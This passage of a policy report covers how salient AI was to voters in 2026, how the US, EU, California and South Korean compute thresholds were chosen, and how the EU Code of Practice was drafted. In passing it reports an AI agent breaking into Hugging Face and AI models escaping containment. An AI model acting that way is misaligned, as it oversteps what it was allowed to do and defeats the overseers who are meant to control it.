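| 2023 | 33 parliaments (Chueri and Törnberg) | Speeches with AI-related words | 1.06% | n/a |
| Jan–Apr 2026 | 33 parliaments (Chueri and Törnberg) | Speeches with AI-related words | 1.70% | n/a |
| Nov 2025–Sep 2026 | US adults (Gallup) | Most important problem, own words | 1% or less | Government, 30% (Sep) |
| Feb 2026 | US voters (Napolitan News Service) | Most important political issue, own words | No category | Economy, 29% |
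| Apr 2026 | Senior congressional staff (Punchbowl News) | Voters' expected top three | 6% | Inflation, 93% |
| Jun 2026 | US voters (Puck) | Biggest issue, from a list | 1% | Cost of living, 29% |
| Sep–Oct 2026 | US voters (Pew Research Center) | "Very important" to vote | 44% | Economy, 84% |
| Oct 2026 | US voters (Boston 25 News) | High priority for Congress | About 40% | Cost of living, about 80% |

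The parliamentary figures show a clear rise. The American polls in the table cover only the past year, and none shows a clear rise or fall.

### The midterm evidence

The highest figure comes from NBC News' exit poll on 3 November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Midterm Voters Sent Data Centers a Message* (2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for the House, including 23% who called them crucial. The issue still ranked last of the five in the poll, behind government corruption at 90% and cost of living at 89%, which suggests that voters readily called any issue they were asked about a major factor.

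News reports differ on what the question covered. Broadband Breakfast describes it as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, give the same percentages for data centers alone. CBS News also found, in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), that AI data centers were a major factor for over half of voters. The American networks have usually shared one exit poll, so the CBS figure may come from the same poll.

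The firm SSRS interviewed tens of thousands of voters in another survey for several news outlets, according to NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026). About four in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll named the economy as the country's most important problem, and three in ten named the state of democracy, according to Mediafax's *Americanii s-au întors împotriva lui Trump*. If each voter gave one answer, that leaves about three in ten for AI and all other issues combined.

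Voters also decided 41 ballot measures, nearly all of them local limits on data centers, and 21 of them were in Ohio. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports that 40 passed. Crowell & Moring's figure of "over 40" is probably a loose version of the same count. One of the 41, in Kansas, concerned a type of battery storage. These results are better evidence of strong feeling than polls are, since people had to organise campaigns to get some of the measures on the ballot. But they don't show what voters think about AI models, because people can vote to ban a data center without having any view on the models that run in it.

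The Conversation's article, written by survey researchers, helps to separate the two. In August they surveyed 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centers in their communities, and asked opponents to explain why in their own words. The most common reason was environmental harm (28%), followed by noise and other effects on quality of life (15%), distrust of AI or the industry (13%), and higher utility bills (10%). One person who expressed distrust wanted AI "proven safe" before wide use. Of these reasons, distrust is the closest to the concerns behind frontier AI rules. Few people gave it, but a question about data centers was likely to draw answers about their local effects rather than about AI itself.

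CBS News found that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters tended to oppose data centers nearby. General unease about AI may make people more likely to object to a data center, even when they cite water or noise as the reason.

### What moved attention

A focusing event is a sudden event that draws public and political attention to a problem. The United States' war with Iran was a strong one. Gallup found that fewer than 0.5% of Americans named war in the Middle East as the top problem in February 2026, but 8% did by April, when the country was at war. Napolitan News Service recorded a faster rise and fall for the immigration enforcement agency ICE, which first appeared as a category in January with 5% of answers, reached 13% a week later and was back to 6% by mid-February.

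AI incidents had no comparable effect. Gallup's technology category rose from below 0.5% to 1% in April, when Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, and fell back in May. It returned to 1% in August, after OpenAI admitted that an agent had broken into Hugging Face. Both increases coincided with incidents, but in a sample of 1,200 people, a single respondent can move the rounded figure from zero to 1%. The category also stood at 1% in December 2025, before either incident. Mythos did prompt a response from officials in Washington, so an event can draw a government's attention while most of the public remains focused on prices.

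The parliamentary data begin two months after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, so they provide no baseline for testing whether the launch started public interest in AI. Press interest is older. Allaham and colleagues cite several studies that found sharp increases in coverage of AI, the earliest from 2017. If the launch made people fear for their jobs, the effect was slow to appear in the survey results in Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026). Pew has asked about two relevant worries since 2022.

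| Date | Very concerned that people can't find jobs | Very concerned about gasoline and energy prices |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2022 | 29% | 69% |
| Jan 2023 | 30% | 60% |
| Jan 2024 | 31% | 51% |
| Sep 2024 | 40% | not available |
| Sep 2025 | 42% | 45% |
| Jan 2026 | 45% | 43% |
| Jul 2026 | 44% | 60% |
| Oct 2026 | 48% | 74% |

Worry about jobs barely changed in ChatGPT's first year, then rose from 2024. Many things besides AI affect that worry, but workers' fear of losing their jobs to technology also rose. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers feared technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Half the public told Pew they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

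Jobs also explain much of the growth in parliamentary speech. Chueri and Törnberg found that 18.0% of AI speeches in 2023 concerned work, against 33.8% in early 2026. Multiplying these by the overall shares gives the proportion of all debate that was about AI and work:

2023: 1.06% × 18.0% ≈ 0.19%

2026: 1.70% × 33.8% ≈ 0.57%

Speech about AI and work tripled, accounting for about 60% of the total rise in speech about AI. Among the responses politicians proposed to AI's effects on work, 55.2% involved encouraging or investing in AI and 21.8% involved regulating or restricting it.

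Energy prices alone can't explain the attention to data centers. In October 2022, 69% of Americans were very concerned about gasoline and energy prices, but data centers were not a campaign issue. The share had fallen to 43% by January 2026, before the war with Iran, and reached 74% that October. Voters also had to see data centers as a cause of high bills, and politicians helped persuade them. Lori Lodes, who runs the climate group Climate Power, told Nazzaro and Frazin that the issue "really defined affordability" for people and that candidates saw it as a huge opportunity.

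Most Americans already opposed having an AI data center in their area well before the campaign's final months. In May, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that seven in ten were opposed. WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026) reports nearly three-quarters opposed in a late-September Quinnipiac University poll, and NBC's exit poll found 76%. The polls used different wording, so the small increases mean little. The campaign probably changed how much weight people gave to a view they already held.

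Politicians had good reason to campaign on AI. In June, Stuart Adams, the longest-serving president of Utah's Senate, lost a Republican primary after championing a vast AI campus, Broadband Breakfast reports. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development" but later announced a halt to new data center permits. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the halt a pause "in name only" and won. Industry-backed candidates also lost elsewhere. By October, 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters told Pew that AI was very important to their vote. In The Conversation's survey, however, majorities in both parties opposed data centers.

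The number of votes this changed is harder to estimate. An analysis in The Conversation found that opponents of data centers were more likely to back Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump's support for data centers may have turned some voters against them.

Expert warnings are the hardest cause to isolate because they tend to coincide with a launch or an incident. When Anthropic held back Mythos, the public got a new product, a warning about it and a demonstration of the danger in one announcement. Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans held that view by October. The experts who gave warnings hoped for this result, but people could also reach the same view after reading about layoffs.

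A war and high prices also drew voters' attention away from AI. About two-thirds of voters named the Iran war among their top issues in AP's *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*. In the same month, YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) reported that a record share of Americans put inflation first, and *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the war ranked highest. When voters rank issues against each other, concerns like these push AI down the list even if people care about it as much as before. They have less effect when voters rate each issue separately, which is one reason Pew's 44% is so much higher than Puck's 1%.

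News about AI can also draw attention away from rules for models. In November, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal strengthened a push in Congress for tighter controls on chip exports, which are unrelated to testing or licensing models.

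Public attention has already moved from one AI issue to another. According to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*, the AI stories in the 2024 campaign were about deepfakes of Taylor Swift and robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice. Two years later they were about prices, jobs and political power. People seem to have replaced one worry about AI with another, whereas Downs expected the public to grow bored with a problem as a whole. Other worries could likewise replace interest in frontier models while interest in AI keeps growing.

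### Support for the rules themselves

Large majorities favour AI regulation in general. Nearly three-quarters of voters in the Quinnipiac poll said they were more likely to support a candidate who wanted stricter guardrails on AI development. Far fewer treat regulation as urgent, as the figures of four in ten from AP-NORC and 1% from Puck suggest. For most people, it comes well behind the cost of living.

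None of these questions mentions a compute threshold, an evaluation requirement or a licence. A person who wants "guardrails" might mean any of the three, or protection for children, or a slower pace of layoffs. A legislator can't use the result to decide whether to set a threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or who should test a model. More specific questions are also problematic, because most respondents learn about the policy from the pollster's description of it. In 2024, supporters and opponents of California's SB 1047 could each cite a poll in their favour.

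Support can be weak because people give an issue low priority or because they change their minds when they hear the other side. Pollsters can test for the second only by presenting counterarguments or interviewing the same people again. Canes-Wrone and de Marchi found that opinions on regulatory subjects are less stable, which is some reason to expect such changes on AI. Opinion on data centers looks firmer. More than two-thirds of the seven in ten who opposed a local one in May did so strongly. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked leaders' support for building data centers nearby, and most of those voters disliked it "a lot".

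By Gormley's measure, data centers were a salient issue in 2026, and AI in general was moderately salient. There is no sign in the polls that the technical content of frontier rules was salient. Six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that would make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Leaders had scheduled the vote before the election, but the bill dealt with the part of AI policy that voters had been following.

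Voters can adopt a numerical threshold when they care about what it controls. In Trenton, a small city in Ohio, neighbors gathered signatures for a charter amendment to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, and 80% of voters approved it. Most voters probably couldn't have explained why the limit was 25 rather than 20 or 30, but they knew it would stop large data centers, and they had a particular one in mind.

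## How were the compute thresholds chosen, and who changes them?

A president, EU negotiators and state legislators adopted the compute thresholds, and officials, companies and researchers have since done most of the debating about them. No electorate has voted on a compute threshold, though Trenton's has voted on megawatts.

### Where the numbers came from

The American threshold of 10^26 operations began as a stopgap. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to define which AI models developers would have to report to the government. Until then, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Pistillo and Villalobos, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, 2025). The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order doesn't explain either number.

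The idea of a compute threshold predates the order. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites only four works that suggest one, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and others, is among the earliest. That paper is a plausible source for the idea, but only drafts or testimony from the people who wrote the order could show that the number came from it too. The circle of specialists was small. Lennart Heim co-wrote at least two of the four works, and Leonie Koessler and Anderljung wrote the paper on risk thresholds with Jonas Schuett.

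Biden's executive order set its threshold, 10^26 operations, above the training compute of every known model. At the end of December 2024, three weeks before Trump revoked the order, Epoch AI's database still listed no model above it. Companies had nevertheless been reporting to the Commerce Department since January 2024, because the order also covered models they were still training or planning, and large computing clusters.

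EU negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that figure, so the European threshold covered the strongest models already on sale, while the American one would apply only to the next generation. Under the AI Act, a model has "high-impact capabilities" if it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and the negotiators used compute as a sign of this. This helps explain why they chose a lower number, near the frontier of 2023, but not why they preferred 10^25 to 2 × 10^25. Nearly all the thresholds are round powers of ten, which suggests that they were not meant to be very precise.

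The American threshold remained in use after Biden's order was revoked. California's SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered new versions of those models if a developer used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on further training. A May 2024 draft also included any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, but the final bill left that clause out. As algorithms improved, the clause would have covered models that fell below the fixed threshold, but developers would have had to predict test results before training.

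When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked whether rules should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. South Korea put the same figure in the decree that implements its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. The figure began as a stopgap and probably became a standard because legislators who copy a number from a well-known legal text have less to explain than those who invent one.

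The European Commission published the calculation behind its threshold of 10^23 FLOP, the level at which it treats a model as general-purpose, so a company that disagrees with the choice can redo it. The preamble to the AI Act mentions models with at least a billion parameters. Officials estimated the training compute of eight widely used models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, which ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Seven of the eight came to 10^23 or more. The models differed almost ninefold in compute because developers had trained them on very different amounts of data, so a threshold of 2 × 10^23 would have been just as defensible.

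| Threshold | Level (FLOP) | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | 10^26 | Commerce Secretary |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | A state agency, from 2027 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Legislature, on a state department's advice |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk (2024) | 10^25 | Commission, by delegated act |
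| EU guidelines, general-purpose models (2025) | 10^23 | Commission, by revising the guidelines |
| South Korea's decree (2026) | 10^26 | Government, by amending the decree |

### Why legislators use compute, and what critics say

The scientific case for compute thresholds rests on scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its developer uses more compute to train it. Models that predict better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm because criminals can put them to worse uses and more people come to rely on them. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to what a model can do and an even cruder guide to the risk it poses.

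Their other reasons are practical. Besides the early estimate that compute allows, they point out that a cloud company that rents out the chips can check the total without learning the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold leaves small firms alone. The Commission's guidelines give a formula that shows how few companies can reach one:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of each chip × share of peak speed achieved

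An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and the Commission assumes that developers achieve half of that. Ten thousand such chips, more than a university department has, would need about 23 days to reach 10^25 operations and nearly eight months to reach 10^26.

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who ran the AI company Cohere's research lab when she published *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* in 2024. Hooker doubted that training compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. She pointed out that many techniques greatly improve a model's performance without adding to its training FLOP.

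Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misdescribed the laws and the purpose of their thresholds. Like Bommasani and colleagues, they see a threshold only as a first filter, and they want later tests to determine which safeguards a model needs. They also expect better algorithms to make a threshold less effective gradually, which would give regulators time to change it.

This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, since the developer of a harmless model only has to do some tests and paperwork. It works less well when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because then nobody has to run the tests that would reveal the danger. The AI Office can deal with that by designating the model, but Californian officials have no such power under SB 53. The argument about gradual erosion also assumes that regulators will act in time.

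The people who set a threshold may disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, but Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it: models just above the threshold may prove fairly harmless, and more small companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper. The right level also depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack, and counting operations doesn't measure either.

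### Ways to stay under a threshold

Any fixed compute threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter has objected that companies can optimise a model to fall below the threshold without making it less dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos studied four techniques that could have this effect and proposed a remedy for each. Their estimates of how much compute the techniques save are rough, because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

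**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller, specially chosen set of data. Biden's order did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted toward its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A developer that spent 9 × 10^25 FLOP on the main training run and 2 × 10^25 on fine-tuning would have used 1.1 × 10^26 in total, but could have argued that only the main run counted. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute, since they find a significant gain in performance at about that point. Fine-tuning is 22% of the original compute in this example, so the model would exceed the threshold.

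SB 53 and the EU both count all fine-tuning by the developer toward the compute threshold. If another company fine-tunes the model, the European Commission normally holds that company responsible for the modified version only when the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

Heim and Koessler would rather not count fine-tuning compute toward the total. They found that fine-tuning typically used about 1% of the compute of the main training run, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. But they also report that improvements made after the main run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If 1% more compute can have that effect, adding it to the total closes a legal gap but does almost nothing to show how capable the model has become. The 1% figure also dates from 2024, and developers have since put far more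 compute into the later stages of training.

**Distillation** means training a new "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. The Commission's guidelines partly address this by requiring a developer to count the compute used to generate private training text with the teacher, including text it discards. The developer need not count the compute used to train the teacher.

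The model with 400 billion parameters from the first section, whose training took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, can serve as a teacher. Suppose it writes a trillion tokens for a student with 40 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token it writes, and six for each token of training, the compute is:

writing the text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

training the student: 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

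The student's official total is about 10^24, a tenth of the European threshold, although the student learned from a model well above that threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to adjust for the compute saved this way when they calculate a student's total. With the maximum factor of ten, this student's total would be almost exactly 10^25.

**Model expansion** starts with a small trained model, adds parameters and continues the training. They estimate that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. At the top of that range, 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would produce a model that would otherwise need 10^26. They recommend adding the saved compute to the model's total. The Commission's guidelines, published later in 2025, require developers who build on existing weights (the trained values of a model's parameters) to count the compute used to produce those weights, but do not adjust for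 the saving.

**Inference** is the computation a model performs when it answers a question. A developer can train a smaller model and have it use more computation on each answer. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than usual can replace about 99% of the training compute, so a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained with 10^26. Neither Biden's order nor the AI Act counted inference compute towards the threshold, and Pistillo and Villalobos propose that regulators consider it.

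Their proposal on inference is the hardest to put into practice. A developer knows how much compute it used for training, but customers may decide after release how long the model runs on each problem. Longer runs also add to the cost of every answer, which is expensive for a chatbot with millions of users but less of an obstacle for someone who needs a handful of very good answers. Capability tests that give the model plenty of time would probably reveal more than a revised formula.

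A developer can also exceed a threshold without knowing it. The Commission accepts compute estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a company that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### How Article 51 works

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies models by capability and treats training compute as evidence of it. If training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model is among the most advanced and therefore poses systemic risk. The presumption is rebuttable, so the company can try to prove otherwise.

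The Commission expects companies to estimate a model's compute before training starts, because they plan large training runs well in advance. Once a company knows that a model will cross the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission, and it must give the compute figure and describe how it made the estimate. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a web page with the law's text as of 27 July 2026, gives the same deadline. A company that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute in case the total grows.

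With its notification, the company can present evidence that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, such as actual or forecast test results. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission regards safeguards as part of the company's duties rather than grounds for exemption. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the company's arguments, the duties end, but it can reverse the decision if the facts change or the company misled it.

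In the guidelines, the Commission says that the level of capability meant by "the most advanced models" can change. It rises as the best models improve, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same. A company with a model at 2 × 10^25 could hardly have denied in 2023 that it was near the frontier, but would have a much better case by late 2026. The right to rebut the presumption can thus make up for an outdated threshold, but only one application at a time, and each application takes up the time of company lawyers and officials.

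The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. It considers factors such as the quality of the training data, the number of users and the model's autonomy. The company can ask for a reassessment after six months. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

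According to one report, the AI Office designated three models in May 2026, but the Commission's announcements don't confirm this. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), published in late July, describes the start of enforcement in detail and names no designated model. *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, a Commission news item of 25 November, mentions "first enforcement actions" and questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, but no designations. The first designations would have been important news, so their absence from these announcements is evidence against the report, though it doesn't disprove it. Article 52(6), reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and any designated model should appear there.

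### The campaign to change the European figure

Recital 111 of the AI Act, part of the preamble reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, states that the 10^25 threshold should be adjusted over time and that the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, which amends details of a law without sending the whole law back to the legislature. The European Parliament and the member states' governments can block a delegated act but can't rewrite it.

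A worldwide pool of experts advised the Commission on how to categorise general-purpose models from September 2024 to June 2025, according to a notice from its Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025). One of their six reports was entirely about compute thresholds. Their work informed the July 2025 guidelines, which explained how to count compute but did not change the 10^25 threshold, because guidelines cannot amend the Act.

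Less than two weeks after the guidelines came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision and a mechanism for rebuttal. Bengio wants outsiders to test frontier models, so support for a revision did not come only from people who wanted lighter rules. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law, which involved many more interests.

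Five months after that briefing, the Commission planned to prioritize a review of the threshold in 2026 and postpone work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The postponement made the review more important, because officials will depend more heavily on the compute figure if those criteria remain vague.

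By April the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to exceed the threshold in the coming months and saw a conflict between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. A company that plans a training run a year ahead needs to know which duties will apply when it finishes.

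The EU's 2026 law simplifying the AI Act delayed many duties for high-risk systems, but the rules for general-purpose models kept their original timetable, according to the National Law Review. In September, udn's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* reported that Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel was still calling for a review of the 10^25 threshold. Martens expected hundreds of models to pass it within a few years and said nobody knew how the AI Office would supervise them all. By then the office had sent requests for information to about 30 AI companies. In November, the scientific panel met to plan its first work. The Commission's list of the topics discussed included evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but not the threshold.

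This looks like Gormley's board room, because the question is technical, few voters have heard of it, and much of the reporting comes from MLex, a subscription news service for regulatory specialists. Under Culpepper's theory, we would expect national governments that speak for their companies to succeed in such a setting. More than a year after France and Germany made their case, there was little sign that they had. The Commission may have been slow, and it may yet raise the figure. But it also controls the procedure, and companies with older models can seek relief through rebuttal, which weakens the case for a general change.

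### How many models are above each line?

Most published counts go back to Epoch AI's estimates, yet they disagree.

| Date | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2024 | About 20 | None known | Pistillo and Villalobos |
| April 2026 | 12 | n/a | Tech Jacks Solutions |
| May 2026 | About 18 | 3 | CSIS |
| May 2026 | More than 30 | n/a | Tech Jacks Solutions |
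| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 | 81 | *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* |

A cumulative count of trained models can't fall from 20 to 12, so the reports probably draw on different lists. Pistillo and Villalobos used Epoch's database of large-scale models, while the compliance firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) pointed readers to Epoch's database of notable models. Counts also depend on whether they include models whose compute Epoch can only guess at. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) took its figure of more than 30 from another outlet and rated the evidence weak. The CSIS count is the most useful for comparing the two thresholds because it applies one method to both.

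According to CSIS figures, raising the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 in May 2026 would have cut the number of models above it from about 18 to three. If the forecast for the end of 2028 is right, the same change would by then exclude only about half of the models above 10^25.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, training runs become ten times larger in about 20 months, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset roughly that much growth. The European threshold would have had to rise 64-fold in three years, to 6.4 × 10^26, to keep its December 2023 position relative to the largest training runs. That would also put it above the American threshold. Raising the threshold this fast would keep the number of regulated models manageable, but it would also exempt models that were frightening enough to regulate three years earlier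 and are no less capable now.

Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would also shift the burden of proof from developers to the AI Office. A model between 10^25 and 10^26 would still legally count as posing systemic risk if it matched the most advanced models, but the AI Office would have to find it and show that it did.

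## How were the evaluation requirements written, and by whom?

The Future of Life Institute's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* lists the AI Act's main duties for companies whose models exceed its compute threshold: evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act gives the threshold as a number, but it doesn't specify which tests to run, what counts as a pass or who does the testing. Thirteen outside experts supplied most of that detail between autumn 2024 and July 2025, in a code that companies are free not to sign.

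### From a short duty to a long code

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that lawmakers added general-purpose AI to the EU AI Act late in the negotiations and left the duties vague. EU technical standards normally fill such gaps, but the standards bodies could not have finished in time, so the legislature chose a code of practice. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, says that technology companies got the binding duties weakened in a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023, and that important safeguards ended up in a voluntary code as a result. The two accounts are compatible, since the shortage of time explains why a code was needed and lobbying may explain why so much was left for it to settle.

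The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting it held two months later. It divided the work among four groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the others with assessing systemic risks, reducing them by technical means, and governing them inside companies. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks. National governments followed the work through their representatives on the AI Board, and public bodies from elsewhere in the world attended as observers.

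The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. The AI Office chose them from experts who had put themselves forward, and financial independence was one of its criteria. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the three groups on systemic risk. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for transparency, helped lead the California report, and Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair for governance, co-wrote both *Frontier AI Regulation* and the paper on risk thresholds. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, vice-chairs Nitarshan Rajkumar and Alexander Zacherl came from Britain's AI Safety Institute, which Rajkumar co-founded and Zacherl joined early.

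The drafters published a first version in November 2024, a second on 19 December and a third on 11 March 2025. An initial consultation had brought 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft brought 354 more. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows how far the drafters had expanded the statute by then. It contained 19 commitments for models with systemic risk, each divided into measures, many with performance indicators. A company would assess a model's risks at these points:

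- before the final training run;
- at set milestones during training, for instance whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown two- to fourfold;
- before deployment, including deployment inside the company;
- at least every six months afterwards.

The company would also define tiers of risk in advance, say which tier was unacceptable, and explain in a report to the AI Office why it had decided to release the model. The drafters asked each company to propose and justify its own pass marks instead of setting them, which is roughly what Koessler and colleagues had recommended for capability thresholds.

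Later versions were shorter. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments on systemic risk, which the final text cut to ten, and no performance indicators. Some of the dropped indicators included numbers that an official could easily have checked. One would have given independent assessors access to a released model within 30 days of asking, and another would have let them publish their findings after 60 days' notice. Without such numbers, companies have more ways to comply, and the AI Office has to argue about what counts as adequate.

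### Outside evaluators

Changes are easiest to trace in the clause on outside evaluation, because the drafters recorded who had asked for what. In the second draft, they reported that some respondents wanted stricter requirements than those in the first draft, while others wanted the whole commitment to be voluntary. Model providers, the companies that develop the models, argued that few qualified assessors existed and that outside assessments could be unnecessarily burdensome. They also feared a "de facto pre-approval regime", which would amount to licensing.

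The drafters kept the requirement but narrowed it. A company would need outside assessors before release only for certain risks, and it could disagree with their conclusions as long as it said so in its report. The report was due only when the model was released, so officials could not delay the launch by failing to act on it. These changes addressed the fear of pre-approval while keeping outside testing mandatory for those risks.

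The third draft still required outside assessment, and the industry objected again. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, argued that the Code should encourage outside assessment rather than require it. It had a good legal argument. Recital 114 of the AI Act lets companies use internal or external testing, so a code that requires external testing arguably goes further than the law it is meant to explain.

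| | Second draft, December 2024 | Position paper, spring 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are outsiders required before release? | Yes, for some risks | No, only encouraged | Yes, with two exceptions |
| When does the clause apply? | The company can't show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on sale, or it lacks the expertise | The model adds risk, and the company also lacks the expertise | Unless the model has already proved comparably safe |
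| What if no qualified assessor is available? | The company tests the model itself and explains why | The encouragement lapses | The company is exempt after reasonable efforts to find one |

The position paper's change from "or" to "and" would have mattered a great deal, because the leading developers employ many of the world's best evaluators and could nearly always have said they had enough expertise. Even the encouragement would then have applied mainly to weaker companies.

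The final rule went against the companies on the main question. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, independent evaluators must assess the model unless one of the two exceptions applies, and the company must give them adequate access. That can include access to the model's internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards. The position paper had called for less emphasis on this kind of access. The final text is slightly weaker than the second draft in one respect, because a lack of in-house expertise no longer triggers outside assessment by itself.

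### The list of risks

The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI listed five systemic risks that every signatory would have to assess: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human oversight, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. A second list, of "additional risks for consideration", included privacy violations and images of child sexual abuse.

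Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had submitted to member states. Both companies asked, in identical words, for discrimination to move to the optional list. The third draft moved it there, so a company had to examine discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

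The sequence suggests influence but doesn't prove it, because the drafters had hundreds of other submissions and a legal reason to make the change. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, but the second draft attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", meaning its habits rather than its abilities. A small, cheap model can also discriminate as badly as a large one. The shared wording does show that two competitors coordinated their lobbying on a single line of a technical annex, which few organisations have the staff to do.

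The third draft provoked most of the public protest. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen, objected that protections for fundamental rights and children had become voluntary. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that the assessment of several risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary", as De La Feld (2025) reported in *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

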